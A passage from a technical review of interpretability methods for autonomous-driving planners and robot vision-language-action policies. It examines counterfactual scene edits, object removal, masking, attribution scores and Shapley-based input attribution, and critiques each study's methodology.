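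The training procedure may be another cause. To make the model more robust, the researchers removed random objects from training scenes labelled "Go", assuming the driver would still have gone. They couldn't do this for "Stop" scenes without knowing which object had made the driver stop. Every masked area in training therefore came with the label "Go", and the model may have learned to treat a mask as a sign that the road is clear. A high "Go" score may come partly from the mask, but masks can't explain the whole ranking, because training this way improved accuracy in all four kinds of scene.

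### Generated street scenes

Other researchers search for a similar street scene that would change the model's decision, much like the counterfactual states generated for Atari agents. Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues, in *STEEX* (2022), start with a map $S$ that labels each pixel as road, car, traffic light and so on. They describe the appearance of each class $c$ with a list of numbers $z_c$, and a generator $G$ draws the scene from the map and these lists. For a decision model $M$ and a target decision $y$, they look for the lists that minimise

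$$L\big(M(G(S,z)),\, y\big) + \lambda \sum_c \|z_c - z_c^{I}\|^2$$

where $z_c^{I}$ describes the original image. The left-hand term is small when the model makes the target decision, and the other keeps the new scene close to the original.

One study searched for image edits that would change the decision of a classifier that judges whether a car can move forward. In one scene, the search turned the traffic light green and switched off the brake lights of the car ahead. When the search could alter only traffic lights, a green light alone was enough to change the decision to "move forward", even with a stopped car blocking the way. Red or green gleams on buildings could also change the decision.

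The search found an altered image that changed the model's decision for more than 99.5% of images, so finding one isn't evidence of a flaw. The content of the change matters more. A gleam on a shop window could plausibly appear on a real street, so that result is a reason to test the model with real reflections.

Jacob and colleagues keep the layout fixed, so they can't test whether an object's position affects the driving model's decision. *OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023) represents a scene as 40 "blobs", each with its own position, size, shape, angle and appearance, and can move, add or remove them. In some scenes, moving the car ahead closer switched the model's decision to "Stop". In another, adding a double line to the road changed the model's decision that the car could go left.

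Zemni and colleagues also tested whether such images help people find a flaw in a model. They trained a classifier to decide whether a car can turn right, but arranged the training so that vehicles on the left also affected the decision. Of 20 people who saw generated scenes alongside the classifier's decisions, 65% mentioned the left side when describing what they had learned, compared with none of the 20 who saw only the original images and decisions. The first group also predicted the classifier's decisions on new images more accurately (70% against 52.5%). The study didn't compare the generated scenes with another kind of explanation, such as a saliency map.

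### Removing the object named in a model's reasoning

Some newer driving systems are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which produce actions from camera images and written input. Many also write an explanation before planning a path, such as "slow down for the pedestrian in the crosswalk". Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested whether the path depends on this explanation and whether both depend on the object it mentions.

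The study covered four models. AutoVLA writes structured reasoning and then produces its path as a series of action tokens. Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 each write a single sentence, and a diffusion model generates the path from the language model's internal values. Alpamayo-1.5 was also trained with reinforcement learning after its supervised training. ORION answers a series of questions about the scene before planning.

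The object-removal test used the first three models and PhysicalAI-AV, a set of 349 recorded driving events with several camera views. The researchers prepared each edit as follows:

1. They extracted the key object from the model's reasoning and checked that it was a single physical object that could be removed.
2. A detector located it in the first frame where it was visible, and a segmentation model traced its outline.
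3. Another model followed the outline through the later frames. They repeated this for every camera that showed the object and corrected the masks by hand.
4. An image editor called ObjectClear replaced the object with background in each frame.
5. They inspected the results and discarded cases with visible flaws or remaining evidence of the object, such as the red glow of a removed car's tail lights.

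The researchers chose ObjectClear after five people rated edits from three tools on a scale from 1 to 5. It averaged 4.61, ahead of RORem at 3.65 and DiffuEraser at 3.40. ObjectClear can extend an edit beyond the mask to remove shadows and reflections.

The final sets contained 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. They differ because the models may mention different objects in the same scene. The researchers then ran each model on the edited images to generate new reasoning and a new planned path, keeping the car's motion history and the text input unchanged.

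None of the new explanations cited the removed object as present or relevant. But the planned path didn't always match the new explanation. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because a stopped truck was blocking the left side of the lane. After the edit, it wrote that it would nudge left because a vehicle was entering from the right, but its planned path stayed about the same.

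The result for the explanations is clear, but the one for the paths is much harder to assess because Manalu and colleagues describe the mismatches without counting them and don't report how far the paths moved on average. They also didn't remove irrelevant objects of similar size for comparison, so a change in the path could come from the editing itself.

### Separating the images from the reasoning

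Even a large change in the path wouldn't show that the new reasoning caused it, because the path also depends directly on the images. Let $a(I,c)$ be the path planned from images $I$ and reasoning $c$, and let $I'$ and $c'$ be the edited images and the new reasoning. The total change has two parts:

$$a(I',c') - a(I,c) = \big[a(I',c) - a(I,c)\big] + \big[a(I',c') - a(I',c)\big]$$

The left bracket is the effect of changing the images while keeping the old reasoning, and the right bracket is the effect of then replacing the reasoning. Separating them requires one extra run, with the edited images and the old reasoning. The researchers could have done this, since they fed altered text to the models in another experiment, but they report tests with altered text only on the original images.

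In that experiment, they deleted the text, replaced it with meaningless filler, inserted a decision from another scene, had a language model rewrite the decision (for example, from "nudge left" to "nudge right"), or negated it with a fixed template. Because a model may react to any change of wording, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase.

They measured the average distance between corresponding points on the old and new paths. For the PhysicalAI-AV events, the table gives this distance as a percentage of how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras.

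| Change to the reasoning | AutoVLA | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 25.9% | 6.8% | 0.2% |
| Meaningless filler | 17.1% | 0.8% | 3.0% |
| Decision from another scene | 4.3% | 2.2% | 14.5% |
| Rewritten decision | 10.1% | 14.9% | 19.5% |
| Negated decision | 1.4% | 3.1% | 18.3% |

AutoVLA's path depended more on whether there was normal text than on which decision the text contained. Alpamayo-1.5 showed the opposite. ORION, tested on a different data set, resembled AutoVLA, and changing the decision in its text moved the path no more than paraphrasing did.

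An explanation can still describe a path accurately without causing it. In unedited PhysicalAI-AV scenes where AutoVLA's reasoning gave a direction, the model's path ended on that side in 66 of 74 cases, but the driving instruction it receives could determine both the text and the path. For Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5, the path matched the stated direction in 59 of 121 and 71 of 155 cases, no better than chance. Some of the mismatches may come from the shape of the road, because the researchers judged direction by where the path ended. On a road that curves right, a car that moves slightly left within its lane still ends up on the right.

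### Blanked cameras as a yardstick

The scaling is meant to make the models comparable, since a half-metre shift in the path may be a larger response for a model whose plans change less with the images. Removing the camera input moved the paths on these events by an average of 2.58 metres for AutoVLA, 3.24 for Alpamayo-R1 and 3.28 for Alpamayo-1.5.

Blanking the cameras is the largest possible pixel perturbation. Using it for comparison assumes that the change in the path measures how much the model normally relies on the camera images. The change may also reflect how the model reacts to an image unlike any in its training. Manalu and colleagues don't specify what they replaced the images with, and the experiments on classifiers showed that different fillings can produce different outputs.

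Suppose the same text edit moves two models' paths by 0.5 metres. When the cameras go blank, one model continues at its previous speed and its path moves by 1 metre, while the other brakes hard and its path moves by 5 metres. Dividing the edit's effect by the effect of blank cameras gives scaled responses of 50% and 10%, even though the edit moved both paths equally. The first model may still use images heavily in ordinary driving, since continuing at the same speed is often close to what it would have done with working cameras.

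Using blank images as the comparison also makes it hard to judge whether a response is weak. Blanking the camera images removes the road, the lane markings and all other traffic, so changing one sentence of the reasoning would probably have a smaller effect, even in a model that followed its reasoning closely. Removing only the object mentioned in the sentence would be a fairer comparison, and the researchers have the edited images for this. Reporting the distances in metres for both tests would make the blank images unnecessary.

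### Edits and features inside a planner

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) used edited images to study a planner's internal values. Their planner takes one front-camera image, the car's motion over the previous four seconds, and a route instruction to go straight, left or right. It proposes 50 paths for the next five seconds and chooses the one with the best predicted score.

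They analysed it with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to represent another network's internal values as a combination of a few features. Because so few are active at once, a researcher can often match a feature to something recognisable, such as a turn or a stop. Their autoencoder had 384 features, with at most 24 active for each image.

An object detector identified what was in the image, and a vision-language model proposed at most one change from a fixed list: the colour or presence of traffic lights, the presence of pedestrians, and the presence or position of stop signs. A diffusion model made the change, and the researchers reran the planner with the same motion history and route instruction.

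A set of 1,000 scenes yielded 615 edited images. The edits turned a green light red in 193 images and a red light green in 95, and added a pedestrian in 145 and a stop sign in 46. The other 136 images had less common edits, such as removing a pedestrian.

In one example, turning a green light red caused large shifts in a small set of features and changed the planned path from driving on to a full stop. In another, adding a stop sign shortened the path. These examples show that changing the image alone can change the plan. However, Gagvani and colleagues don't report the average change in the path for any type of edit, so it isn't clear how typical these examples are.

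They also tested whether the features that responded to an edit could cause braking, by artificially raising one feature at a time and observing the planned path. For edits that should make the car stop, the change in braking had the same sign as the feature's response to the edit in 61% of cases, and the correlation between the two was 0.172. This explains only about 3% of the variation, so a feature's response to a red light is a poor guide to whether that feature makes this planner brake.

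Part of the reason may be that they raised each feature in the scenes where it was naturally most active, which weren't necessarily the edited ones. Activation patching, described earlier for vision-language models, would test the link more directly. One could run the planner on the image with the red light, restore a feature to its value for the green light, and see whether the car drives on.

The edits also had flaws, and the study didn't check where pixels had changed, as was done for edited photographs. In one image, the editor placed a stop sign oddly, warped the scene and deleted parked cars. In another, it added a pedestrian on the pavement, too far from the car's path to give much reason to brake. The researchers also count as a failure a case where the stop sign was clearly visible but barely shortened the planned path. The planner may have been at fault there rather than the edit,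 and leaving such cases out would make the planner look more responsive than it is.

### Agreement between cameras and frames

Editing an object out of one camera image leaves it in the other images, whereas an object that is really gone from the street is missing from every camera and frame. If a model receives four camera views and a tester removes a cyclist from only one, the model's path may stay the same because the cyclist is still visible in another view. The path may also stay the same if the cyclist remains in earlier frames, since a cyclist who was there half a second ago is probably still nearby.

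Gagvani and colleagues used a planner that takes a single image, so a removed object can't remain visible in another frame or camera. Manalu and colleagues removed each object from every frame and camera where it was visible, which took 1,332 masks for the 157 objects in the Alpamayo-1.5 set, or about eight per object.

However, ObjectClear edits each image separately. After removing a lorry, it might fill the gap with a parked car in one frame and an empty kerb in the next, or with a hedge in one camera's image and a wall in another's. Each image can look convincing even when the images together show an impossible scene. A model that compares frames to detect movement might respond to these changes as if something were moving.

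The human ratings wouldn't reveal this inconsistency, because they didn't cover whether the new background agreed across frames or cameras. They covered realism, how well the object and its visual effects were removed, and whether the rest of the picture stayed the same. DiffuEraser, the lowest-rated of the three tools, was the only one designed for video. A tester could measure the inconsistency by aligning neighbouring frames and comparing the filled areas, or by removing a small irrelevant object from the same sequence and checking whether the path changes.

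### The car's own motion

The motion history can also reveal the removed object. Suppose a car has slowed from 10 to 6 metres per second over the last two seconds because a pedestrian is crossing. If it keeps slowing at the same rate, it will stop after another 3 seconds and 9 metres. A planner that only extends the recent motion will plan the same stop with or without the pedestrian in the picture.

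An unchanged path then has at least two explanations. The planner may ignore pedestrians, or it may normally respond to them but also treat the braking as evidence that it should stop. Deleting the speed and acceleration values wouldn't fully remove the ambiguity for a model that takes several frames, because changes in the background also show that the car is slowing.

Gagvani and colleagues cite earlier findings that the car's past motion alone can give good results on tests with recorded drives. To measure how strongly past motion affects their own planner, they ran 9,000 images with each of the three route instructions and two motion histories, one for a stopped car and one for a car moving steadily at 5.96 metres per second. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the planner's internal features, and its combinations with the other inputs accounted for another 18.5%.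 About two-thirds of the variation didn't involve the image. These shares depend on the choice of two very different motion histories, and they describe the internal features, not the planned path.

The history conflicts with some edits more than others. A traffic light can change at any moment, so a red light ahead of a car that hasn't begun to brake is ordinary. But a stop sign doesn't appear suddenly, so a driver approaching one would usually have started to slow down. A steady speed therefore suggests that there is no sign, and the test may underestimate how strongly the planner responds to signs in normal driving.

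The best time to test the removal of an object is just before the car first reacts to it. If the recording doesn't include a suitable moment, the tester can run both the original and edited images with several plausible histories of the car's motion. These runs can show whether a planner never brakes for a pedestrian or does so only when the car is already slowing, which are different problems.

### What happens after the planned path

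Both 2026 studies are open-loop tests, in which the model plans from recorded images and the car never follows the plan. Gagvani and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. In a closed-loop test, the model's actions determine what it sees next, so small differences can grow or disappear.

For example, two planners might each shorten their path by one metre when a stop sign appears in the distance. As the car gets closer, one could brake harder with each new image and stop at the line, while the other might keep making the same small correction and drive past it. The replay gives both the same score. It can also make a harmless difference look serious when a planner reacts late to an edited image but still has enough distance to stop.

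Adding more recorded frames doesn't help once the car in the test would have driven further than the real one did, because the cameras should then show the street from a position the recording doesn't include. A driving simulator can produce that view. It can also delete a pedestrian before the car starts to brake, so that every camera, every frame and the motion history are consistent. However, the planner is then responding to simulated images, which may differ from real ones in ways that also affect its decisions.

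## Masking and editing camera images for robot policies

As with driving models, researchers can test a robot policy open-loop or closed-loop. In an open-loop test, they alter a recorded frame and measure how much the policy's next action changes. In a closed-loop test, they alter every frame while the robot works and count how often it completes the task. Simulators make it practical to run thousands of closed-loop trials.

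### Scoring regions by random blurring

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) adapted RISE to robots in *Embodied Interpretability* and called the result the Interventional Significance Score (ISS). They tested it on π0.5, a VLA model that controls a robot arm using a written instruction and images from front, overhead and wrist cameras. Each action consists of seven joint angles and a command to open or close the gripper.

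To score the regions of a recorded frame, they proceed as follows:

1. Run the policy on the original images and store its action.
2. Draw a random mask on a grid of 7 by 7 cells, as in RISE.
3. Replace the hidden areas with a blurred copy of the image.
4. Run the policy again and compute the squared distance between the new action and the stored one.
5. Add this number to the total of every hidden pixel.
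6. Repeat with 100 masks and divide each total by the number of times a pixel is hidden on average.

With $V$ for the original image, $\tilde V_k$ for the image altered with mask $m_k$, $\pi$ for the policy, $N$ for the number of masks and $p$ for the probability that a cell is kept, the map is

$$S = \frac{1}{N(1-p)} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \left\|\pi(\tilde V_k) - \pi(V)\right\|^2 (1 - m_k)$$

Computing one map takes 5.18 seconds, compared with 0.079 seconds for a single run of the policy. To save time, the method scores only some of the frames in a recording and interpolates the maps in between.

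The paper leaves two settings unclear. The algorithm defines $p$ as the probability of keeping a cell, but the table of settings lists it as the mask ratio, so the chosen value of 0.3 could mean that the masks hide 70% of the image or 30%. The formula uses a blurred filling, but a later passage equates its strength with that of random noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 in brightness. A blur with a standard deviation of 0.25 pixels would leave the image practically unchanged, so the filling may have been noise.

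As with RISE, even a pixel with no influence scores above zero. That doesn't affect the ranking of pixels if the averages are exact, but averages over 100 masks have some error. If each cell is hidden with probability 0.3, it is hidden 30 times on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100 \cdot 0.3 \cdot 0.7}$, or about 4.6. The formula always divides by 30, so a cell hidden 35 times will score about 17% higher than one hidden 30 times, even if the policy responds to both in the same way. Zhang and colleagues prefer the fixed divisor because it makes the estimate unbiased, meaning correct on average over many sets of masks. But their algorithm draws one set of masks for a whole recording, so the same cells get inflated scores in every frame.

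### The nuisance mass ratio

To summarise a map as one number, Zhang and colleagues divide each image into three parts: the robot itself, the objects and surfaces that the task requires, and everything else. The third part, which they call the nuisance region, includes walls, reflections and objects that play no role in the task. The simulator supplies the exact outlines. If $H_k$ is the set of the $k$% highest-scoring pixels and $\Omega$ is the nuisance region, the nuisance mass ratio is

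$$\text{NMR}_k = \frac{|H_k \cap \Omega|}{|H_k|}$$

averaged over images. For example, if 1,000 of the 5,000 highest-scoring pixels lie on the wall, the ratio is 0.2. A policy that uses only the robot and the relevant objects should have a ratio near zero.

The researchers compared the ratio with success rates on 41 simulated tasks, running 25 trials per task with each of five random seeds. They had trained π0.5 on 18 of the tasks, and it succeeded in 59.1% of trials on those and 24.0% on the other 23. The correlation between the ratio and the success rate was negative at all five cut-offs they tried ($k$ = 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20) and strongest at $k = 10$, where it was −0.77. They chose 10 because of this result, and choosing the best of five exaggerates the correlation somewhat.

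The plot has 205 points, one for each combination of task and seed, but they aren't independent. For instance, the success rate for putting money in a safe was 28% with every seed. Treating the data as 41 independent tasks gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.87 to −0.61, so the association is still clear.

It is harder to say what the association means. Zhang and colleagues see it as evidence that policies fail because they rely on irrelevant parts of the image. Three other explanations would produce a similar correlation:

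- Unfamiliar tasks may make the policy unstable. In the chosen configuration, masking changed the actions more than six times as much on unseen tasks as on seen ones. If almost any blur disturbs the policy, high scores will spread over the whole image, including the wall, and the policy will also fail more often.
- Some tasks involve small objects. One cell of the grid covers about 2% of the image, so a cell that hides a small peg also hides the background around it, and that background gets the same score. Small objects also tend to require more precise movements. The policy never managed to put a ring on a peg, although it had trained on that task.
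- The nuisance region is larger in some scenes than in others. If it covers 80% of the image, even a random map will have a ratio of about 0.8.

A ratio also doesn't show how large the response is. A policy that hardly uses its cameras may have very low scores everywhere, and small random differences will then decide which pixels are in the top 10%. Reporting the average change in the action along with the ratio would reveal this.

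### The causal claim behind the score

*Embodied Interpretability* describes one intervention in its theory and uses another in its experiments. In the theory, the researcher replaces one token, the network's internal code for a small square of the image, with the average of all image tokens. Zhang and colleagues argue that the result stays within the range of inputs the network was trained on. This is uncertain even for tokens, because an average of many codes need not match the code of any real square. The argument doesn't apply to the algorithm used in the experiments, which blurs large areas of the image before the network turns them into tokens.

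The theory also measures the effect differently. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy's action distributions before and after the change. If both are normal distributions with the same fixed variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction and means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, the divergence is

$$\frac{\|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The squared change in the action is then a fair substitute. But π0.5 produces actions by flow matching, which gradually turns random noise into an action. The possible actions need not follow a normal distribution. If a robot can grasp a pot by either handle, a small change in the image might switch it from one to the other. The squared change would be large even though both actions are good. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the score can fail in such cases.

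They also prove that the estimate is unbiased, so with enough masks, the score for a region approaches the average change in the action when that region and a random selection of others are hidden. The proof does not show that blurring a wall is a good way to test whether the policy relies on the wall.

Another problem is that they chose the mask number and mask ratio by trying 20 combinations and picking the one that changed the actions least. By that standard, the ideal mask would hide nothing. Using more masks should make the average change more precise without systematically raising or lowering it. But at the chosen ratio, the average change was 0.0055, 0.0037, 0.0041 and 0.0053 for 50, 100, 150 and 200 masks, so the minimum at 100 may be partly due to chance.

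To check the maps, Zhang and colleagues altered the nuisance regions in 1,000 recordings by changing their texture, warping them or blurring patches of them. They then correlated the change in each map with the change in the action. The correlations were 0.64 to 0.78 for ISS, 0.49 to 0.64 for maps of the image encoder's attention, and 0.33 to 0.47 for maps of how large each token's values were. ISS has an advantage because it is computed from changes in the action. The patch test is also partly circular, like the insertion tests on Atari agents, because it uses the same kind of mask as ISS.

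In another test, they added noise to the nuisance regions and checked how stable the maps were. ISS maps had a cosine similarity of 0.995 with the originals, compared with 0.959 for attention and 0.999 for token size. They used only the 200 recordings in which noise over the whole image had changed the actions least, so the test provides little evidence about frames where the policy is easily disturbed. The reported change in the action was 0.002 for two of the methods and 0.011 for the third, which is odd because the choice of explanation method can't affect what the policy does.

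None of these tests shows that a high-scoring background region causes failures. The researchers computed the maps on recorded episodes and measured success in separate trials with unaltered images. A direct test would be to remove such a region from the camera images while the robot works and check whether the robot succeeds more often.

### Removing distractions during execution

Hancock, Ren and Majumdar (2024) introduced BYOVLA in *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust*. The method looks for parts of the camera image that are irrelevant to the task but affect the policy's actions. It inpaints or recolours those parts while the robot is working and gives the policy the edited image, without changing the policy itself.

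Editing an object out of a robot's camera images tests more than an attribution map does. If the robot fails with a toy on the table but succeeds once the toy is edited out of its images, the toy's appearance probably contributed to the failures. Inpainting an equally large region to which the policy is insensitive would show whether the choice of region matters.

The method still depends on correctly judging what is irrelevant. A mug that the instruction doesn't mention may be in the arm's path, and a policy that can't see it may knock it over. The definition of the nuisance region has the same weakness, since it counts unneeded objects as irrelevant to the ideal action.

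### Masking objects, the robot and the background

In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) masked parts of the image throughout each trial and recorded whether the robot completed its task. They used four sets of ten tasks each from LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks. LIBERO-10 has long tasks with several steps, and the other three sets vary the object, the spatial arrangement and the goal, respectively.

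They hid the target objects, the gripper, the rest of the robot or the background in every camera view and compared three ways of filling the hidden region. Painting it in the colour of its surroundings removes its appearance and most of its outline. Filling it with black hides colour and texture but leaves a silhouette. A mosaic blurs details into coarse blocks and keeps some of the shape.

The table gives average success rates over the four sets, in per cent. Without masks, π0.5 succeeded in 86.6% of trials, OpenVLA in 69.5% and OpenVLA-OFT in 96.2%. OpenVLA produces its actions as a sequence of tokens, and OpenVLA-OFT is a version that outputs continuous values directly.

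| Model and masked region | Background colour | Black | Mosaic |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5: target objects | 10 | 41 | 57 |
| π0.5: gripper | 34 | 80 | 74 |
| π0.5: whole robot | 30 | 72 | 68 |
| π0.5: robot except gripper | 80 | 82 | 84 |
| π0.5: background | not reported | 61 | 79 |
| OpenVLA: target objects | 22 | 53 | 56 |
| OpenVLA: gripper | 17 | 61 | 35 |
| OpenVLA: whole robot | 0 | 4 | 3 |
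| OpenVLA: robot except gripper | 23 | 22 | 30 |
| OpenVLA: background | not reported | 40 | 67 |
| OpenVLA-OFT: target objects | 36 | 49 | 78 |
| OpenVLA-OFT: gripper | 93 | 95 | 97 |
| OpenVLA-OFT: whole robot | 78 | 87 | 92 |
| OpenVLA-OFT: robot except gripper | 91 | 92 | 94 |
| OpenVLA-OFT: background | not reported | 69 | 91 |

What fills a masked region often matters as much as which region is masked. π0.5 succeeded in 34% of trials when the gripper was painted in the background colour, and in 80% when it was painted black. The policy probably needs to see where its gripper is, and a black silhouette is enough for that, much as the outline of a pair of sunglasses was enough for image classifiers. A test that used only black would have suggested that π0.5 hardly needs to see its gripper.

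Shi and colleagues write that masking the target objects caused the largest drop for both π0.5 and OpenVLA, with losses of 76.45 and 60.25 points, but their table lists the second figure under OpenVLA-OFT. OpenVLA lost 47.75 points when its targets were painted over and 69.42 when the whole robot was, so its performance depended more on the image of the robot than on the image of the target, at least under these masks.

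OpenVLA-OFT may tolerate a hidden gripper because it also receives proprioception, the robot's own measurement of its position, and so can find its arm without the cameras. The versions of π0.5 and OpenVLA in these tests received no such input. But proprioception can't be the whole explanation. A fourth model, X-VLA, didn't receive it either, according to the paper's overview, yet it succeeded in about 95% of trials with the gripper painted over, compared with 97% without masks.

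### Success without seeing the target

A good policy's success rate should drop sharply when the robot can't see the object it has to pick up, so success is the surprising result. X-VLA averaged 76% with its targets painted in the background colour. In one LIBERO-Object task, it put the ketchup in the basket in every trial, although the ketchup was painted over in its images.

X-VLA may have learned where the ketchup usually stands, or it may have used traces that the mask did not cover, such as a shadow. Moving the ketchup while keeping it hidden would help distinguish these explanations. If success fell to almost nothing, the policy was probably going to a remembered place. If the policy followed the ketchup to its new position, the images still contained cues to where it was. Without this test, a high score under masking could be mistaken for robustness.

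The results for the background are also difficult to interpret. All three models in the table lost 25 to 30 points with a black background but only 3 to 8 with a mosaic one, which keeps coarse shapes and colours. This difference fits Shi and colleagues' conclusion that the policies use the layout of the scene, but it could also arise because a mostly black image disturbs the network. In LIBERO-Object, where each task is to put a different item in a basket, OpenVLA-OFT with a black background succeeded with the chocolate pudding in every trial but with the cream cheese in only 2%. A general dependence on the layout is unlikely to affect two such similar tasks so differently.

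Realistic changes to the background, such as a different tabletop or wall, would be better evidence. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses the robustness of VLA models by changing the LIBERO tasks in controlled ways. Shi and colleagues cite it among studies that found VLA policies to be sensitive to distractors and changed backgrounds, while Zhang and colleagues cite it among studies in which actions followed a similar trend even with the images completely masked. These findings are compatible, because a policy might have a default movement for each task that it follows when the images are masked, and still go wrong when they show something unfamiliar.

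### Changing the instruction

*VLA-Trace* also describes edits to the scene layout, but it reports editing results only for the instruction. The researchers replaced the object named in seven LIBERO-10 instructions and compared success before and after.

| Original object | Object in the edited instruction | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato sauce | Ketchup | 55% | 60% |
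| Butter | Milk | 100% | 90% |
| Moka pot | Frying pan | 75% | 30% |
| Black bowl | White bottle | 90% | 30% |
| White mug, and yellow and white mug | Red mug and yellow mug | 80% | 70% |
| Book | Mug | 90% | 30% |
| White mug | Red mug | 75% | 100% |

Shi and colleagues don't specify which model produced these figures or whether "success" after the edit means completing the original task or the new one. They interpret the results as showing that the policy often keeps to the original task, which makes sense only if "success" means completing that task. If so, a robot told to fetch the ketchup still delivered the tomato sauce in 60% of trials.

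The drops to 30% show that the wording had some effect, but not that the robot followed the new instruction. It may have reached for the wrong object or stopped moving. Counting how often it completed the new task would show whether the policy followed the edited instruction or was merely disrupted by it. Judging by the percentages, there were probably about 20 trials for each instruction, so the change from 55% to 60% could easily be due to chance.

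Together with the masks, these edits show that needing to see an object is different from using its identity. A policy may fail when its target disappears because it needs something to aim at, yet still pick up the tomato sauce when asked for ketchup. Masking the sauce can't reveal this. A test would have to replace the sauce with a ketchup bottle in the same place, or swap the positions of the two while keeping the instruction the same.

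A related experiment shows that π0.5 does use its instruction. Shi and colleagues blocked connections inside the network and measured success on all four sets of tasks. Success fell only from 96.9% to 95.6% when they prevented the part that produces actions from reading the instruction directly, but it fell to 1.0% when they blocked that part's access to the image. When they instead stopped the image and the instruction from exchanging information earlier in the network, success fell to 40.0% overall, and from 96.0% to 11.5% on the set that varies the goal. The instruction thus seems to affect the action largely by changing how the network represents the image.

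In this experiment, π0.5 had a 93.5% success rate on LIBERO-10 without any intervention, but the unmasked rate in the masking experiment was 75.0%. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Results can be meaningfully compared within each experiment, but not between the two.

### Why a change in one action may not affect the task

ISS measures how much the next action changes, while the masking trials measure whether the robot completes the task. As in the stop-sign example for driving models, the same initial change can lead to different outcomes.

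A simple model makes this concrete. Suppose that a gripper is off course by $e_t$ centimetres when the policy plans its next movement, that the policy corrects a fraction $g$ of the error each time, and that a change to the image pushes the gripper off by a further $b$ centimetres. Then

$$e_{t+1} = (1-g)\,e_t + b$$

Suppose $g$ is 0.5, $b$ is 2 centimetres, and the robot can grasp a cup from up to 3 centimetres away. In each of the following cases, the change to the image causes an error of 2 centimetres after one step. If the change affects only one frame, the error then falls to 1 centimetre and to 0.5, and the grasp succeeds. If the change affects every frame, the error approaches $b/g$, or 4 centimetres, and the grasp fails. If the change also hides the cup, the policy can't correct anything, and the error grows by 2 centimetres at every step.

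Conversely, a slight change in the gripper's command at the moment of lifting can make the robot drop the cup, although the same change would be harmless while the arm is still moving towards it.

### Attribution to task success

Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, attribute a policy's success to its inputs. They tested OpenVLA-OFT on 30 LIBERO tasks, ten each from the Spatial, Object and Goal sets. For each stage of a task, their method scores four whole inputs (the outside camera, the wrist camera, proprioception and the instruction) rather than regions of an image.

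They begin with one successful run and divide it into three to six phases at points where the robot's movements change. The policy plans eight movements at a time, so they shift each boundary to the nearest moment when the policy receives new input. A block is one input during one phase, such as "wrist camera during phase 2". They then rerun the task from the same starting state with some blocks replaced. They replace camera images with an average of many images from the same set of tasks. The simulator continues from whatever the robot does, so an early error affects all later images.

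Each block's score is its estimated Shapley value for task success. The estimate uses 128 random orders for restoring the blocks, and in each order the whole task is run once before any block is restored and again after each one. A task with five phases has 20 blocks, so this requires $128 \times 21$, or 2,688, complete runs. Testing every combination of blocks would require $2^{20}$, or about a million.

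In 25 of the 30 tasks, the most important input changed at least once from one phase to the next. In the Spatial set, for example, the wrist camera was prominent early, and proprioception became more important later. A map averaged over the whole task would hide these changes.

Kim and Park compared their ranking with one based on how much each replacement changed the immediate action. In the deletion test, they replaced the one to five highest-ranked blocks and measured how much success fell. In the insertion test, they kept only those blocks and measured how much success returned. Higher scores are better in both tests.

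| Ranking | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values for task success | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Effect on success of replacing one block | 0.780 | 0.017 |
| Change in the immediate action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| Random order | 0.278 | 0.005 |

Ranking blocks by the immediate action change works far better than a random ranking but worse than the Shapley values on both tests, and the differences are larger than chance would explain. For deletion, replacing one block at a time and measuring task success works about as well as the Shapley values, so much of the improvement seems to come from measuring success rather than from the Shapley values' elaborate averaging. Insertion scores are low for every method because a robot can rarely finish a task with only a few blocks of normal input.

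The comparison somewhat favours the methods that use task success, because the test also measures task success and uses the same replacement images. But task success is the relevant outcome for someone who wants to know what a robot needs to complete its task.

The scores still depend on the replacement image, so running the task to the end doesn't remove missingness bias. Kim and Park repeated the attribution with grey images, heavy blur and noise, and the rank correlations between the four versions ranged from 0.734 to 0.816. The three highest-ranked blocks overlapped by 86% to 93%. This agreement is much better than that between black and grey patches on Atari agents, but whole cameras are easier to rank consistently than small regions.

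### Recovery from an early error

Kim and Park also examined whether later inputs can make up for the loss of earlier ones. For an early block $i$ and a later block $j$, let $V(S)$ be the chance of success when the blocks in $S$ are intact. Their measure of interaction is

$$\left[V(S \cup \{i,j\}) - V(S \cup \{i\})\right] - \left[V(S \cup \{j\}) - V(S)\right]$$

averaged over different sets $S$. The left bracket is the benefit of $j$ when $i$ is intact, and the right bracket is its benefit when $i$ is missing. A negative value means that $j$ helps more when $i$ is missing, as a backup would.

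Among the 1,046 pairs with a negative value, the average benefit of the later block rose about 3.3-fold, from 0.025 to 0.082, when the earlier one was missing. This increase is expected, because the researchers selected the pairs for having it. A fresh set of runs gives better evidence. In those runs, 38 of the pairs selected for negative values still averaged −0.066, while the 52 pairs selected for positive values averaged +0.182. The effect was therefore stronger where two inputs are needed together than where one backs up the other.

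The robot's path was a poor indicator of whether it had recovered. In 62.5% of the backup pairs that passed an initial check for damage, averaged over tasks, the later input helped preserve success without bringing the gripper back towards its original path. The average distance from that path grew from 2.4 to 10.5 centimetres. A robot can approach a bowl from another side and still pick it up, so a large and lasting change in its movements may not affect the outcome.

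The phases are less well defined in these altered runs because Kim and Park keep the boundaries at the same times as in the original run. If an early replacement delays the robot by two seconds, the block meant to cover the grasp may instead cover the approach, and its score mixes the two. Defining a phase by what the robot is doing, such as touching the object, would avoid this but would make the length of each replacement vary between runs.

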